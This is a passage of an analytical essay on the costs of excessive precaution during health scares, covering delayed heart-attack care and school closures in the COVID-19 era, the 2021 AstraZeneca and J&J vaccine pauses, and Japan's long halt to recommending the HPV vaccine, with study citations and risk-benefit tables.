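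*Reduction of hospitalizations for myocardial infarction in Italy in the COVID-19 era* (De Rosa, Spaccarotella and colleagues, 2020) compared one week of March 2020 with the same week in 2019. Admissions for the most severe type of heart attack fell by about 27%, and the death rate among these patients rose from 4.1% to 13.7%. A small part of this increase could be explained by patients with milder attacks staying away, which would raise the death rate without any additional deaths. If all of the missing patients would have survived, their absence would have raised the rate to about 5.6%. The rest of the increase must have other causes, probably including patients who came too late, hospitals that were slower to treat them, and patients who also had COVID-19.

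The same difficulty applies to deaths outside hospitals. Wadhera and colleagues (2021) found that deaths from heart disease rose in the United States in spring 2020, and that in New York City they more than doubled relative to the usual pattern. Some of these people probably died because they were afraid to call an ambulance. Others may have called one but waited too long because the emergency services were overwhelmed, or died of undiagnosed COVID-19. New York had the worst outbreak, so all three causes would have been strongest there.

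There is no reliable count of the deaths caused by exaggerated fear alone. The clearest mistake was staying home with symptoms of a heart attack or stroke. For most people who did so, an untreated heart attack was much more dangerous than the chance of catching the virus in a hospital. Postponing a routine screening test by a few weeks in April 2020 was more sensible, because a short delay rarely matters and the clinic needed its staff and protective equipment for other patients.

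### What school closures cost

By April 2020, governments had closed schools for more than a billion children. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell, 2023) combined the results of 42 studies from 15 countries. On average, students had fallen behind by 0.14 standard deviations, or about 35% of what they would normally learn in a school year. The losses were larger in math than in reading and larger among poorer children. The studies included hardly any data from low-income countries, where schools were often closed for longest and fewer children could study online.

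Closures did not cause all of these losses. Children also missed school because they were ill or in quarantine, and some lost relatives or saw their parents lose jobs. Data from the Netherlands better isolate the effect of closures, because schools there closed for only eight weeks and students took national tests shortly before and after. Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021), in *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a loss equal to about a fifth of a school year, roughly as long as the schools were closed. The typical student learned little or nothing at home, even though the country has excellent internet access. In Sweden, where schools for younger children stayed open, Hallin and colleagues (2022) found no loss in primary students' reading.

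In the United States, math pass rates also fell more in districts that taught online. *Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores* (Jack, Halloran and colleagues, 2023) compared districts in 11 states, where the share of students who passed state math tests fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points between 2019 and 2021. Within the same local areas, the fall was about 13 points smaller in districts that taught fully in person than in those that taught fully online. Districts were not randomly assigned to open or close, so they may have differed in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to those differences alone.

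Students have recovered only part of the loss. In the 2024 National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test of a representative sample of American students, fourth-graders had regained two of the five points they had lost in math since 2019, and eighth-graders had regained none of the eight they had lost. Reading scores fell by another two points in both grades between 2022 and 2024, when schools were open. Closures can't have directly caused that further decline, so they shouldn't be blamed for the whole difference between 2019 and 2024.

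### What closures did to transmission

The benefits of closing schools are less certain than the costs. Most governments closed schools at about the same time as they banned large gatherings and told people to stay at home, so the effect of any one measure is hard to isolate. In *Do school closures and school reopenings affect community transmission of COVID-19?*, Walsh and colleagues (2021) reviewed 40 studies. Among the more reliable studies of closures, half found that they reduced transmission, by up to 60%, and half found no effect.

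Sweden again allows a better comparison, because in March 2020 it moved students over 16 to online teaching but kept schools open for younger ones. *The effects of school closures on SARS-CoV-2 among parents and teachers* (Vlachos, Hertegård and Svaleryd, 2021) compared the parents and teachers of the two groups. Parents whose children still went to school were about 17% more likely to test positive than parents whose children were taught online, and teachers at open schools were about twice as likely to test positive as those who taught online. So open schools did spread the virus to adults during the first wave, before vaccines and with few precautions such as masks.

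Researchers have no agreed way to weigh lost learning against infections. Christakis and colleagues (2020) tried to express both in years of life, and estimated that closing American primary schools in spring 2020 could cost the students 5.5 million years of life. They assumed that students who missed weeks of school would eventually complete less education, and that less education would shorten their lives. Better-educated people live longer, but partly because they differ in other ways, and missing a few weeks at age eight may have little effect on when someone leaves school. The estimate is too uncertain to settle whether the closures did net harm.

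### Which closures were reasonable

In March 2020, it was reasonable to close schools for several weeks, even without the false belief that children were in great danger. Early Chinese data suggested that few children became seriously ill, but nobody knew how readily they infected adults, and children are important spreaders of flu. Hospitals in northern Italy were already running out of intensive care beds. In a short closure, students would lose some learning that they might later make up, whereas an uncontrolled outbreak could have killed many people within weeks.

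The case for closing schools weakened within months. Denmark reopened schools for its youngest students on April 15, 2020, and infections continued to fall. At the end of June, the American Academy of Pediatrics urged that plans for the new school year start from the goal of having students physically present. By autumn, governments had good evidence that children were at very low risk, and reason to think younger ones could return with precautions. It was then hard to justify keeping primary schools closed where infection rates were low, particularly if bars and restaurants were open.

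Some later school closures could be reasonable despite the low risk to children, because teachers and older relatives were still vulnerable. When Britain closed its schools again in January 2021, a more infectious variant was spreading, hospitals were close to capacity, and most old people were not yet vaccinated. Delaying infections by a few weeks could save lives that the same delay could not have saved a year later. The case for closure was also stronger for secondary schools, whose students are more likely to spread the virus and better able to study alone.

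Many American districts kept teaching online well into spring 2021, and such a reason is harder to find for them. In January, Honein, Barrios and Brooks of the CDC wrote that there was little evidence that schools had contributed meaningfully to community transmission. Teachers across the country could get vaccinated from March. Graso's respondents still held exaggerated beliefs about the danger to children that April, and such beliefs may have helped to keep schools closed, but there is little direct evidence that they did. Hartney and Finger (2022), in *Politics, Markets, and Pandemics*, found that local partisanship and the strength of teachers' unions were better predictors than local infection rates of whether districts reopened in autumn 2020.

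The longest closure was in Uganda, where most students did not return to their classrooms until January 2022, almost two years after schools closed. The government wanted to vaccinate teachers before reopening, and vaccines arrived late. But Uganda has one of the world's youngest populations, so fewer people were at high risk, and few children could study online. By 2021, keeping its schools closed was a much clearer case of excessive precaution than closing schools for a few weeks in March 2020.

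## The AstraZeneca and Johnson and Johnson vaccine pauses of 2021

The COVID-19 vaccines from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson (J&J) in rare cases caused severe blood clots, some of them fatal. When the first cases came to light in spring 2021, most EU countries stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine for a week or more, and the United States stopped using the J&J vaccine for ten days. The danger was real, but people dispute whether the pauses were proportionate at a time when COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day worldwide.

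### From the first reports to the pauses

By March 10, 2021, the European Medicines Agency had received 30 reports of clotting events among about 5 million people given the AstraZeneca vaccine (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022, *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*). The agency saw no increase in clots overall, and the World Health Organization recommended continuing. Many governments suspended the vaccine anyway, though Britain kept using it. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) counts 17 EU member states that had suspended it by March 16, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain.

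On March 18 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) finished a preliminary review. About 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. Among them, EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) lists 18 cases of clots in the veins that drain blood from the brain and seven cases of clots in multiple blood vessels. The agency thought a causal link was possible but unproven, and concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks.

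Most countries resumed within about a week, but their policies then diverged, as Pugh and colleagues describe. Germany soon limited the vaccine to people over 60 and priority groups, then dropped the age limit in May to speed up vaccination. Denmark never resumed. Britain began offering people under 30 a different vaccine on April 7 and later raised the age to 40.

In the United States, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration recommended pausing use of the J&J vaccine on April 13, after six cases of clots in the brain's veins among about 7 million doses. They lifted the pause on April 23. By then they knew of 15 cases, 13 of them in women under 50.

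### How the overall count hid the danger

The patients had clots in unusual places, such as the veins of the brain or abdomen, and low levels of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. People with few platelets normally bleed too easily, but in this condition antibodies seem to attach to a protein called platelet factor 4 and activate the platelets, which then get used up in clots. Doctors call the condition thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome, or TTS. *Immune Responses against SARS-CoV-2*, a review of research on immunity to the virus, compares it to a known reaction to heparin, a common blood thinner. The review also describes two young women in Graz, Austria, who developed severe, persistent headaches one to two weeks after their first AstraZeneca dose.

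Ordinary clots in the deep veins are far more common than clots in the brain's veins. *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19* (Faranda, Alberti and colleagues, 2021) uses a figure of 1,800 ordinary clots a year per million people in France. At that rate, about 110 of the 1.6 million people vaccinated in Germany would have had one in any two weeks, with or without the vaccine. Clots in the brain's veins affect only 5 to 16 people per million a year, according to *Cerebral venous sinus thrombosis associated with thrombocytopenia post-vaccination for COVID-19* (Castelli, Pognani and colleagues, 2021). In two weeks, one would expect no more than one case in the German group, but the authorities had found seven. Six extra cases would hardly change a total of 110, but they meant the rare kind of clot was at least seven times as common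 as usual.

Britain's low rate of cases was weak evidence that the German cases were a coincidence, because England had vaccinated the oldest people first. Britain's regulator had seen less than one case per million vaccinated people, compared with about four per million in Germany. The German patients were aged 20 to 50, while England was still only inviting people aged 56 and over by mid-March. Many European countries, by contrast, had given the AstraZeneca vaccine mainly to people under 60, who turned out to be at greater risk from it.

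Within weeks there was stronger evidence that the vaccine was causing the clots, and too much of it to put down to coincidence. EMA's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) describes the agency's April review of 62 cases of clots in the brain and 24 in the abdomen, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million vaccinated people. The cases clustered in the two weeks after vaccination, and laboratories found the antibodies in patients' blood. The J&J vaccine, which like AstraZeneca's uses a modified cold virus to carry genetic instructions into cells, caused the same syndrome. The mRNA vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna don't use a virus. *Take a Second Look*, a 2021 case report, notes that doctors had seen brain clots after mRNA vaccines too, but without the syndrome. By mid-May, a population study had confirmed that clots of this kind were more common in AstraZeneca recipients than in the general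 population.

The risk was highest for young adults. *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60* (Palladino, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2021) used European reports up to April 28. Its figures imply about 12 extra cases per million vaccinated people aged 18 to 24 of the two kinds of clot most suspected of being linked to the vaccine, six per million aged 25 to 49, and three per million aged 50 to 59. Early British estimates were similar, at 11 per million for people in their 20s and two per million for people in their 60s.

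These early estimates were too low, probably because doctors were still learning to recognize the syndrome. The British regulator later put the rate at about 21 per million first doses in adults under 50 and 11 per million in older people. In the United States, the CDC confirmed 54 cases after about 14 million J&J doses, or roughly four per million, compared with less than one per million when the pause began. The British figure from March was too low by a factor of about ten or more.

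### Benefits and risks at different ages

Palladino and colleagues estimated how many COVID-19 deaths the AstraZeneca vaccine would prevent in Italy for each death it caused. For people in their 20s, the calculation runs as follows:

- COVID-19 was killing them at a rate of 13.7 per million a year, or 9.1 per million over the eight months that the researchers assumed protection would last. A vaccine with 72% efficacy would prevent 6.6 of those deaths.
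- About 401 per million normally have a clot of any kind in a year, or 15.4 per million in two weeks. Vaccinated people had 3.82 times as many, which means 43 extra clots. If 22% were fatal, the vaccine would cause 9.6 deaths per million.

Dividing 6.6 by 9.6 gives a ratio of about 0.7. The table shows ratios calculated the same way for the other age groups. Its last column gives the ratios that Palladino and colleagues published, which come from 100,000 simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the inputs.

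| Age | COVID-19 deaths prevented per million vaccinated | Deaths from extra clots per million vaccinated | Published ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 0.70 (0.27–2.11) |
| 30–49 | 49 | 2.2 | 22.9 (10.1–186.4) |
| 50–59 | 268 | No measured excess | 1,577 (1,177–2,121) |

For people in their 20s, the interval runs from well below 1 to above 2, so the data could not show whether the vaccine would save more of them than it killed. For people over 30, the benefits were clearly greater.

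The ratio of 1,577 is much less precise than it looks. Vaccinated people in their 50s had only 41% as many reported clots as normal, probably because doctors had not reported them all. Since there was no measured excess, the ratio depends on how the simulation handled a number close to zero. In an updated analysis that counted only the two most suspicious kinds of clot, the ratio was 305 for people in their 50s, 22.7 for ages 25 to 49, and 1.48 (interval 0.33 to 5.54) for ages 18 to 24. Underreporting does not change the conclusion for people over 30. Even if doctors had failed to report 80% of clots, the ratio for ages 25 to 49 would have been 4.6.

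The calculation understates the vaccine's benefits. It uses efficacy against infection, but efficacy against death was probably above 90%, and using that figure would raise each ratio by about a quarter. It also excludes the infections that vaccinated people would otherwise have passed on to others.

Whether the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks depends heavily on how much virus is circulating, because the level of infection changes the danger from COVID-19 but not the danger from the vaccine. Palladino and colleagues used death rates from a severe winter and spring in Italy. At half those rates, the ratio of benefit to risk would be 0.35 for people in their 20s and about 11 for those aged 30 to 49.

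The Winton Centre, a group at Cambridge that specializes in communicating risk, published a comparison that made this visible. Pugh and colleagues give its estimates for 100,000 people over 16 weeks:

| Age | Clots caused by the vaccine | Intensive care admissions prevented, high exposure | Intensive care admissions prevented, low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 127.7 | 14.1 |

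For people in their 20s, the vaccine's benefits clearly outweighed its risks in a large outbreak, but the risks slightly outweighed the benefits in a small one. For people in their 60s, the benefits outweighed the risks in both.

The supply of other vaccines matters just as much. The Italian ratios compare a vaccinated person with someone who remains unprotected for eight months. If a person could get an equally good vaccine without the clotting risk after one month, the AstraZeneca vaccine would add only one month of protection. At a constant infection rate, the ratios would fall to an eighth of their values: about 3 for ages 30 to 49, and 0.09 for people in their 20s. For people in their 50s, the lower ratio of 305 would still be about 38.

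Tran Kiem, Andronico and colleagues (2021), in *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria*, modeled this situation for France from May to September 2021. (Vaxzevria is the AstraZeneca vaccine's brand name.) They assumed France could give 500,000 mRNA doses and 100,000 AstraZeneca doses a day. In their model, dropping the AstraZeneca vaccine delayed the vaccination target by a few days for people over 55 and by up to 20 days for younger adults. The model also counted infections that vaccinated people would not pass on.

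In the French model, giving the vaccine only to people aged 55 and over would prevent 355 COVID-19 deaths in that group and cause three deaths from clots. Making it available to all adults would prevent four deaths among people aged 18 to 29 and cause 12, and prevent six among people in their 30s and cause nine. In the Italian study, the benefits of vaccinating people in their 30s far outweighed the risks. The results differ mainly because people in France could soon get a different vaccine.

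In the French model, the vaccine prevented more intensive care admissions than it caused at every age, because COVID-19 puts many more young people in intensive care than it kills. Vaccinating young adults also protected others. The model predicted 38,100 hospital admissions if all adults could receive the vaccine, 42,400 if only people over 55 could, and 45,900 if France stopped using it. An age limit therefore protected young adults from clots but left more people of all ages exposed to COVID-19.

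### Deaths from delayed doses

A pause reduces the harm from clots only if the authorities use the time to change who gets the vaccine or to improve treatment. If everyone gets the same vaccine a week later, the pause prevents no clots. Meanwhile, people waiting for a dose may catch the virus. Pugh and colleagues suggest that the harm depends on how many people have to wait, how likely they are to die if infected, how widespread the virus is, and how many are waiting for a second dose. In mid-March 2021, the proportion of people infected varied about a hundredfold across Europe, from 0.015% to 1.5%, so the same pause could do far more harm in one country than in another.

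Faranda and colleagues estimated the deaths for Italy and France while the suspensions were still recent. Their model divides the population into people who can catch the virus, people incubating it, infectious people and immune people, and moves them between the groups day by day. They assumed that each country was giving 100,000 AstraZeneca doses a day, that a dose was 59% effective, and that vaccination would resume at the same speed after the pause. They also assumed that each infected person initially infected 1.16 others in Italy and 1.02 in France. These are the extra COVID-19 deaths over 500 days:

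| Length of suspension | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 260 | 130 |
| 7 days | 790 | 160 |
| 14 days | 1,700 | 430 |
| 500 days | 9,000 | 1,200 |

The researchers calculated that even if the vaccine had caused every suspected clot and all of them had been fatal, 500 days of vaccination would cause only about 300 deaths in either country. Under the same assumptions, the 700,000 doses missed in a week would have caused about four.

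Faranda and colleagues present their figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the totals are probably much too high. In the model, 1.5% of infectious people die each day and the average person is infectious for 2.7 days, so about 4% of infected people die, while most estimates for western Europe were around 1% or lower. The model also treats people of all ages alike. Its death toll would have fallen by about half if the countries had given twice as many doses after the pause for as many days as it had lasted.

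A simpler calculation gives a much lower figure. At the Italian death rates above, making 700,000 people in their 50s wait a week would cause about five deaths among them. The infections they passed on would add more deaths, and the number would be much higher for people in their 70s or 80s. But it is hard to reach 790 without very pessimistic assumptions.

The balance of risks depends heavily on age. By the same method, a week's delay for 700,000 people in their 20s would cause less than one COVID-19 death. If the pause led the government to give them another vaccine, it would prevent roughly three to seven deaths from clots, depending on which of the Italian estimates is right. Pausing for the young while continuing for the old would have been better than a complete suspension.

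In mid-March, governments knew that COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old, but not yet that the vaccine was riskier for the young. Later that month, EMA's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine* still reported no specific risk factors, including age. Even if the clotting risk had been equal at all ages, people over 60 had much more to lose by waiting, so there was already a good case for continuing to vaccinate them.

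### Whether the pauses made people refuse vaccines

Critics of the European suspensions feared they would do lasting damage to public confidence. In polls that Agosti and colleagues cite, the share of Italians who thought the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe rose by 27 percentage points in a few weeks, to 43%. But the controversy could have caused the rise even if Italy had not suspended the vaccine.

Jain and Lorgelly tried to isolate the effect of the suspensions with a difference-in-differences analysis. They compared the change in vaccination rates in 19 European countries that paused the vaccine with the change over the same weeks in nine that did not, and adjusted for vaccine supplies. By early May, the share of adults with at least one dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.52 percentage points lower than expected in the countries that paused, and the share with two doses was 1.49 points lower.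 Neither difference was statistically significant. For the AstraZeneca vaccine alone, the differences were also small and not significant.

This null result does not rule out a harmful effect. The data on first doses are compatible with roughly anything from a fall of six percentage points to a rise of five. News of the suspensions also reached people in countries that did not suspend the vaccine, and the study excluded Denmark and Norway, which did not resume using it. Vaccines were scarce that spring, and someone else was often waiting for a dose that one person refused, so an increase in refusals might not have shown up in the totals until later.

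Surveys of people's intentions did find an effect. Agosti and colleagues surveyed 35,390 unvaccinated people online in 28 countries from mid-February to late March. After the suspensions, the share who said they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by 5 to 7 percentage points more in the countries that had suspended the vaccine than in the others. The researchers recruited respondents through Facebook, so the sample was not representative, and they tracked opinions for less than two weeks after most of the suspensions.

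*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) compared survey answers in the EU week by week and found that hesitancy rose 4 points in the week after the suspensions, but that most of the rise then disappeared. The rise was concentrated among people with little trust in science. The two studies probably used the same survey, so they should not count as independent evidence. Together with the uptake data, they suggest that the suspensions briefly put some people off vaccination, but that few of them went on to refuse it.

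*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people in the United States before, during and after the J&J pause. Among 56,193 unvaccinated respondents, the share who wanted to delay or refuse vaccination rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then stopped rising. This trend doesn't show whether the pause changed people's minds, because eager people were leaving the group as they got vaccinated, which made the remaining people look more hesitant even if nobody's views changed. Among all respondents, including the vaccinated, about 43% were hesitant before and during the pause, and 40% afterward. These figures show no sign of a large loss of confidence, though without a comparison group the survey can't show what would have happened if the vaccine had remained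 in use.

People's own accounts of how the pause affected them sound more worrying. When Salmon and colleagues described it to unvaccinated people, 48% said it made them less willing to get the J&J vaccine, and 43% said the same about the mRNA vaccines, which had not caused the syndrome. Among people who distrusted the CDC, 64% said they became less willing to get an mRNA vaccine, compared with 22% of those who trusted it.

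Such answers may exaggerate the pause's effect, since people who already dislike vaccines can give it as a reason. Mishra and Dexter (2024) tried to avoid this in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* by asking people what they would have thought if the pause had not happened. Among 557 unvaccinated people, nearly half said the pause had reduced their confidence in the J&J vaccine's safety, but about three quarters reported no change in their intention to get an mRNA vaccine.

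The same survey has some of the best evidence that people overestimated the danger. Participants read a CDC web page that mentioned "a small number of reports" of the clots, and then guessed the number. The correct answer was six. In a group recruited for their neutral or negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, 69% guessed 100 or more, as did 47% of a second group with more favorable views. Those guesses were at least 16 times too high, though guessing the number of reports is different from judging one's own risk. Printing the number on the page would probably have prevented much of the error.

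### Whether a warning would have been enough

The best medical argument for pausing was that doctors might harm patients by giving them the usual treatment. Doctors normally treat clots in the brain's veins with heparin, even when there is some bleeding. Because the new syndrome resembled a dangerous reaction to heparin, specialists feared that the drug would make it worse. A doctor who had not heard of the syndrome might also send home a young patient with a headache. During a pause, health authorities could tell hospitals which symptoms to look for, which blood tests to order and which drug to avoid, while nobody new was getting the vaccine.

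Defenders also argue that openness earns trust. A regulator that investigates six cases in 7 million doses shows that it is paying attention, and one that appears to hide a danger may lose the public's confidence for years. Salmon and colleagues' survey offers some support for this, since 34% of respondents said that learning about the pause had increased their trust in the vaccine safety system. But among those who distrusted the CDC, 52% said it had reduced their trust, so openness seems to have worked best on people who already trusted the authorities.

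The case against pausing is that governments could have been just as open without it. Britain kept vaccinating, published its case counts and changed its advice for young adults once the pattern was clear. The EMA sent warnings to doctors and told vaccinated people which symptoms to watch for, neither of which required a pause. A pause attracts more attention than a letter to doctors, but it also leads some people to conclude that the vaccine is unsafe.

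Even a pause did not ensure that patients heard the warning. In a follow-up survey by Salmon and colleagues, 17.5% of 1,845 people who received the J&J vaccine after the pause said nobody had told them about the clots. Some may have forgotten, but the result suggests that the quality of the warning matters more than whether officials stop vaccinating while they write it.

A suspension also takes the decision away from people who would accept the risk. Pugh and colleagues reject the rule that avoiding harm from a vaccine must always come first, because it ignores the people who die waiting. One alternative is to offer a vaccine only to groups whose own expected benefit exceeds their risk, which would have excluded many people in their 20s. Pugh and colleagues point out that this would be paternalistic, and some of those excluded might reasonably want the vaccine to protect their relatives.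 Counting benefits to other people would make more young people eligible, but it would also expose them to a risk mainly for the sake of the old. This is easier to defend if the young people know that and agree.

In mid-March, nobody knew exactly how large the vaccine's risk was. That uncertainty needed explaining, but it didn't necessarily justify taking away people's choice to be vaccinated. A 70-year-old could have understood that Germany had found seven cases among 1.6 million vaccinated people, and that COVID-19 killed about one in 60 infected people in their early 70s.

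Officials may also have suspended the vaccine to avoid blame. People can trace a death from a clot to the vaccine and to whoever approved it, but nobody can identify who died of COVID-19 because of a week's delay. In Italy, authorities were investigating health workers for manslaughter after patients they had vaccinated died. Under such pressure, a government may pause vaccination even when it expects the delay to cause more deaths than the vaccine would.

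The American pause is easier to defend than the European suspensions. J&J doses were a small share of the American supply, and most people could get an mRNA vaccine instead, so the delay probably caused few deaths. Continuing with a clear warning might have worked about as well. In much of Europe, vaccines were scarce and infections were rising. Stopping the AstraZeneca vaccine for young adults was reasonable there, particularly once other doses became available, but stopping it for people over 60 exposed them to a much greater danger than the one it was meant to prevent. Even so, most of the European suspensions lasted only about a week, whereas Japan stopped recommending the HPV vaccine for more than eight years.

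## Japan's halt to recommending the HPV vaccine, 2013 to 2021

In June 2013 Japan's health ministry stopped recommending the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancers, because some girls had reported lasting pain and trouble moving after getting it. The ministry described the halt as temporary but did not decide to end it until November 2021. By then, girls from several birth years had passed the age for free vaccination, and hardly any of them had received a dose.

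### Why the harm takes decades to appear

HPV spreads through sex. Most infections clear up, but a persistent one can damage cervical cells, which can become cancerous years later. *Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus Types 16/18 and Effect of Vaccination* reports that types 16 and 18 cause about 70% of cervical cancers, and that Japan had 10,879 new cases of cervical cancer in 2019 and 2,887 deaths from it in 2020. The vaccine prevents infection but does not cure it, so it works best in girls who have not yet been exposed to the virus.

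Cervical cancer often strikes women in their 30s and 40s, so a girl who missed the vaccine at 13 in 2014 might fall ill in 2035 or 2045. Researchers can look for earlier signs, first infections at around age 20 and then abnormal cells in screening smears. Countries that started vaccinating early already have data on cancer itself. *Latest Information on the HPV Vaccine* (Sekine et al., 2026), a review in Japanese, cites a Swedish study of 1.67 million women. Cervical cancer was 88% less common in women vaccinated by age 16 than in unvaccinated women, and 53% less common in those vaccinated between 17 and 30.

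### From the first reports to the halt

Japan began paying for the vaccine in 2010. Yagi, Ueda and colleagues (2024), in *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan*, calculated that 72% of girls born in fiscal years 1994 to 1999 received at least one dose. (Japan's fiscal year starts in April.)

In March 2013 the *Asahi Shimbun*, a leading newspaper, published a story about a teenager who had difficulty walking and doing math after vaccination. The alarm spread quickly, according to *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026). Other newspapers turned against the vaccine, and parents formed a victims' group backed by politicians, doctors and lawyers. Videos of girls with uncontrollable movements circulated on television and social media. In May the health ministry's committee on adverse reactions examined the cases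 and found no sign that the vaccine had caused the symptoms. On June 14 the committee nevertheless advised the ministry to stop actively recommending the vaccine, which had joined the national program ten weeks earlier.

The vaccine stayed free for any girl in the target age group who asked for it, but local authorities stopped promoting it. Coverage was 68% among girls born in fiscal 1999, 14% among those born in 2000 and 0.8% among those born in 2002.

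Frightening news alone might have caused some of that fall. Denmark and Ireland had similar scares a few years later, with television documentaries about girls who believed the vaccine had made them ill. Their governments kept recommending it, and vaccination coverage fell to 47% in Denmark and 55% in Ireland before information campaigns reversed most of the decline. The countries differ in other ways (Ireland, for example, vaccinates girls at school), but the comparison suggests that frightening news could have halved Japan's vaccination coverage and that the halt caused much of the remaining fall.

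### The Nagoya study

In 2015, the city of Nagoya commissioned an investigation at the request of the area's victims' group. For *No association between HPV vaccine and reported post-vaccination symptoms*, Suzuki and Hosono (2018) sent a questionnaire to all 71,177 young women in Nagoya born between April 1994 and April 2001. The questionnaire covered 24 symptoms, which the researchers chose with the victims' group, and whether the women had received the vaccine. The researchers analyzed 29,846 replies, from 20,748 vaccinated and 9,098 unvaccinated women.

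The table gives some of the results. An odds ratio of 1 means a symptom was equally common in both groups after adjusting for age. The adjustment matters because the vaccinated women were older on average and had had more years to develop symptoms.

| Symptom | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe headache | 10.4% | 10.3% | 0.95 (0.87–1.05) |
| Memory decline | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |
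| Involuntary movements | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.20 (0.87–1.66) |
| Unable to walk normally | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.94 (0.56–1.60) |
| Needing a cane or wheelchair | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.55 (0.28–1.09) |

None of the 24 symptoms was significantly more common among vaccinated women. The girls in the videos were genuinely ill, but unvaccinated girls developed similar symptoms at about the same rate.

Some of the secondary results were less reassuring. Vaccinated women were more likely to have seen a doctor about headaches, irregular periods or heavy bleeding. When Suzuki and Hosono excluded women whose symptoms began before the vaccination years, weakness in the hands and feet became significantly more common among the vaccinated, and so did hospital visits for 13 of the 24 symptoms. The most extreme ratios between the two groups depend on only two unvaccinated women. The others could mean that vaccinated women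 had more serious symptoms, or that two years of alarming news had led them to see a doctor about symptoms that others ignored, and it is impossible to tell which from the survey. With 24 symptoms and several ways of analyzing the data, chance would also produce a few significant results.

Fewer than half of the women replied, and the survey was too small to detect a very rare harm. It would almost certainly have missed the clotting syndrome that the AstraZeneca vaccine caused in 2021, since a harm that affects 20 people in a million would be expected to produce less than one case among 20,748. Doctors could recognize that syndrome as a distinctive illness, but the Japanese symptoms were varied and fairly common among unvaccinated girls. Comparing rates was therefore the right test, and it found no link to vaccination. For rarer conditions, Suzuki and Hosono cite studies from other countries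 that found no increase in chronic pain syndromes, multiple sclerosis or blood clots after HPV vaccination.

### The dispute over the Nagoya data

Nagoya published the survey answers, and other researchers have reached different conclusions from them. Yaju and Tsubaki reported a possible association in 2019 after accounting for the time between vaccination, symptoms and the survey. In *A Reassessment of Serious Adverse Events After Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*, Suzumura (2025) looked only at vaccinated women and compared the number of symptoms that began in the two years before the first dose with the number that began in the two years after a dose. Suzumura reasoned that the two numbers should be about equal if vaccination made no difference. For 22 of the 24 symptoms, significantly more cases began afterward. All 25 women who gave a usable date for difficulty walking said it began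 after vaccination.

One would expect a lopsided count even if the vaccine did nothing. Many of these complaints become more common as girls go through their teens. The questionnaire asked only about symptoms since the sixth year of elementary school, when girls are 11 or 12, so it covered little time before vaccination for someone vaccinated at 13. The period after vaccination was longer, running from the first dose until two years after the last. A woman who blames the vaccine may also remember her symptoms as starting after it. Most of the women gave no usable dates, so Suzumura had to exclude, for example, 1,594 of the 2,284 cases of dizziness.

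Comparing vaccinated women with unvaccinated women of the same age removes most of these problems, though not the effect of faulty memory. Suzumura accepts that the method is not conclusive and suggests repeating the comparison with doctors' records.

A group of Japanese doctors continued to suspect the vaccine. In *A Long-Term Observation on the Possible Adverse Effects in Japanese Adolescent Girls*, Hineno and Ikeda (2021) examined 200 patients and attributed the symptoms of 87 to vaccination, using their own diagnostic criteria, though they acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated a causal link. Data from a clinic that sees only people who fell ill after vaccination cannot show how many would have fallen ill without it.

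### The modeled cost

Simms, Hanley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of HPV vaccine hesitancy on cervical cancer in Japan*, estimated the harm the missed doses would cause. Using Japanese data, they modelled how HPV spreads, how infections progress to cancer, and how screening and treatment change the outcome. They compared the actual collapse in coverage with a scenario in which 70% of 12-year-olds had continued to get the vaccine from 2013.

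The collapse in vaccination up to 2019 would lead to 24,600 to 27,300 extra cases of cervical cancer and 5,000 to 5,700 extra deaths over the lifetimes of women born between 1994 and 2007. Another year without recovery would add 700 to 800 deaths among girls who turned 12 in 2020. *Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan's current policy* uses a simpler Japanese model, in which a woman's risk of cancer is proportional to her risk of infection, and gives slightly higher figures for each birth year.

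Most of these deaths would occur decades from now, and better screening or treatment could prevent many of them. Japan could raise screening rates considerably. *Effectiveness of HPV vaccination against the development of high-grade cervical lesions* reports that only 15% of women aged 20 to 24 attended screening in 2019. The models' estimates are therefore best understood as forecasts of how many women will die if nothing else changes.

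Simms and colleagues' estimates show how large the vaccine's harm would have to be to justify the halt. Most of the loss fell on the about 4.3 million girls born in fiscal years 2000 to 2007. If 70% of them had received the vaccine, the estimates imply that it would have prevented roughly 80 to 90 cancers and 16 to 19 deaths for every 10,000 girls vaccinated. In the Nagoya data, the upper end of the confidence interval for needing a cane or wheelchair corresponds to fewer than two extra cases per 10,000. A disability at 14 comes much sooner than a cancer at 40, but the prevented harm would still be greater if the disability were given considerably more weight.

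### Infections and abnormal smears by birth year

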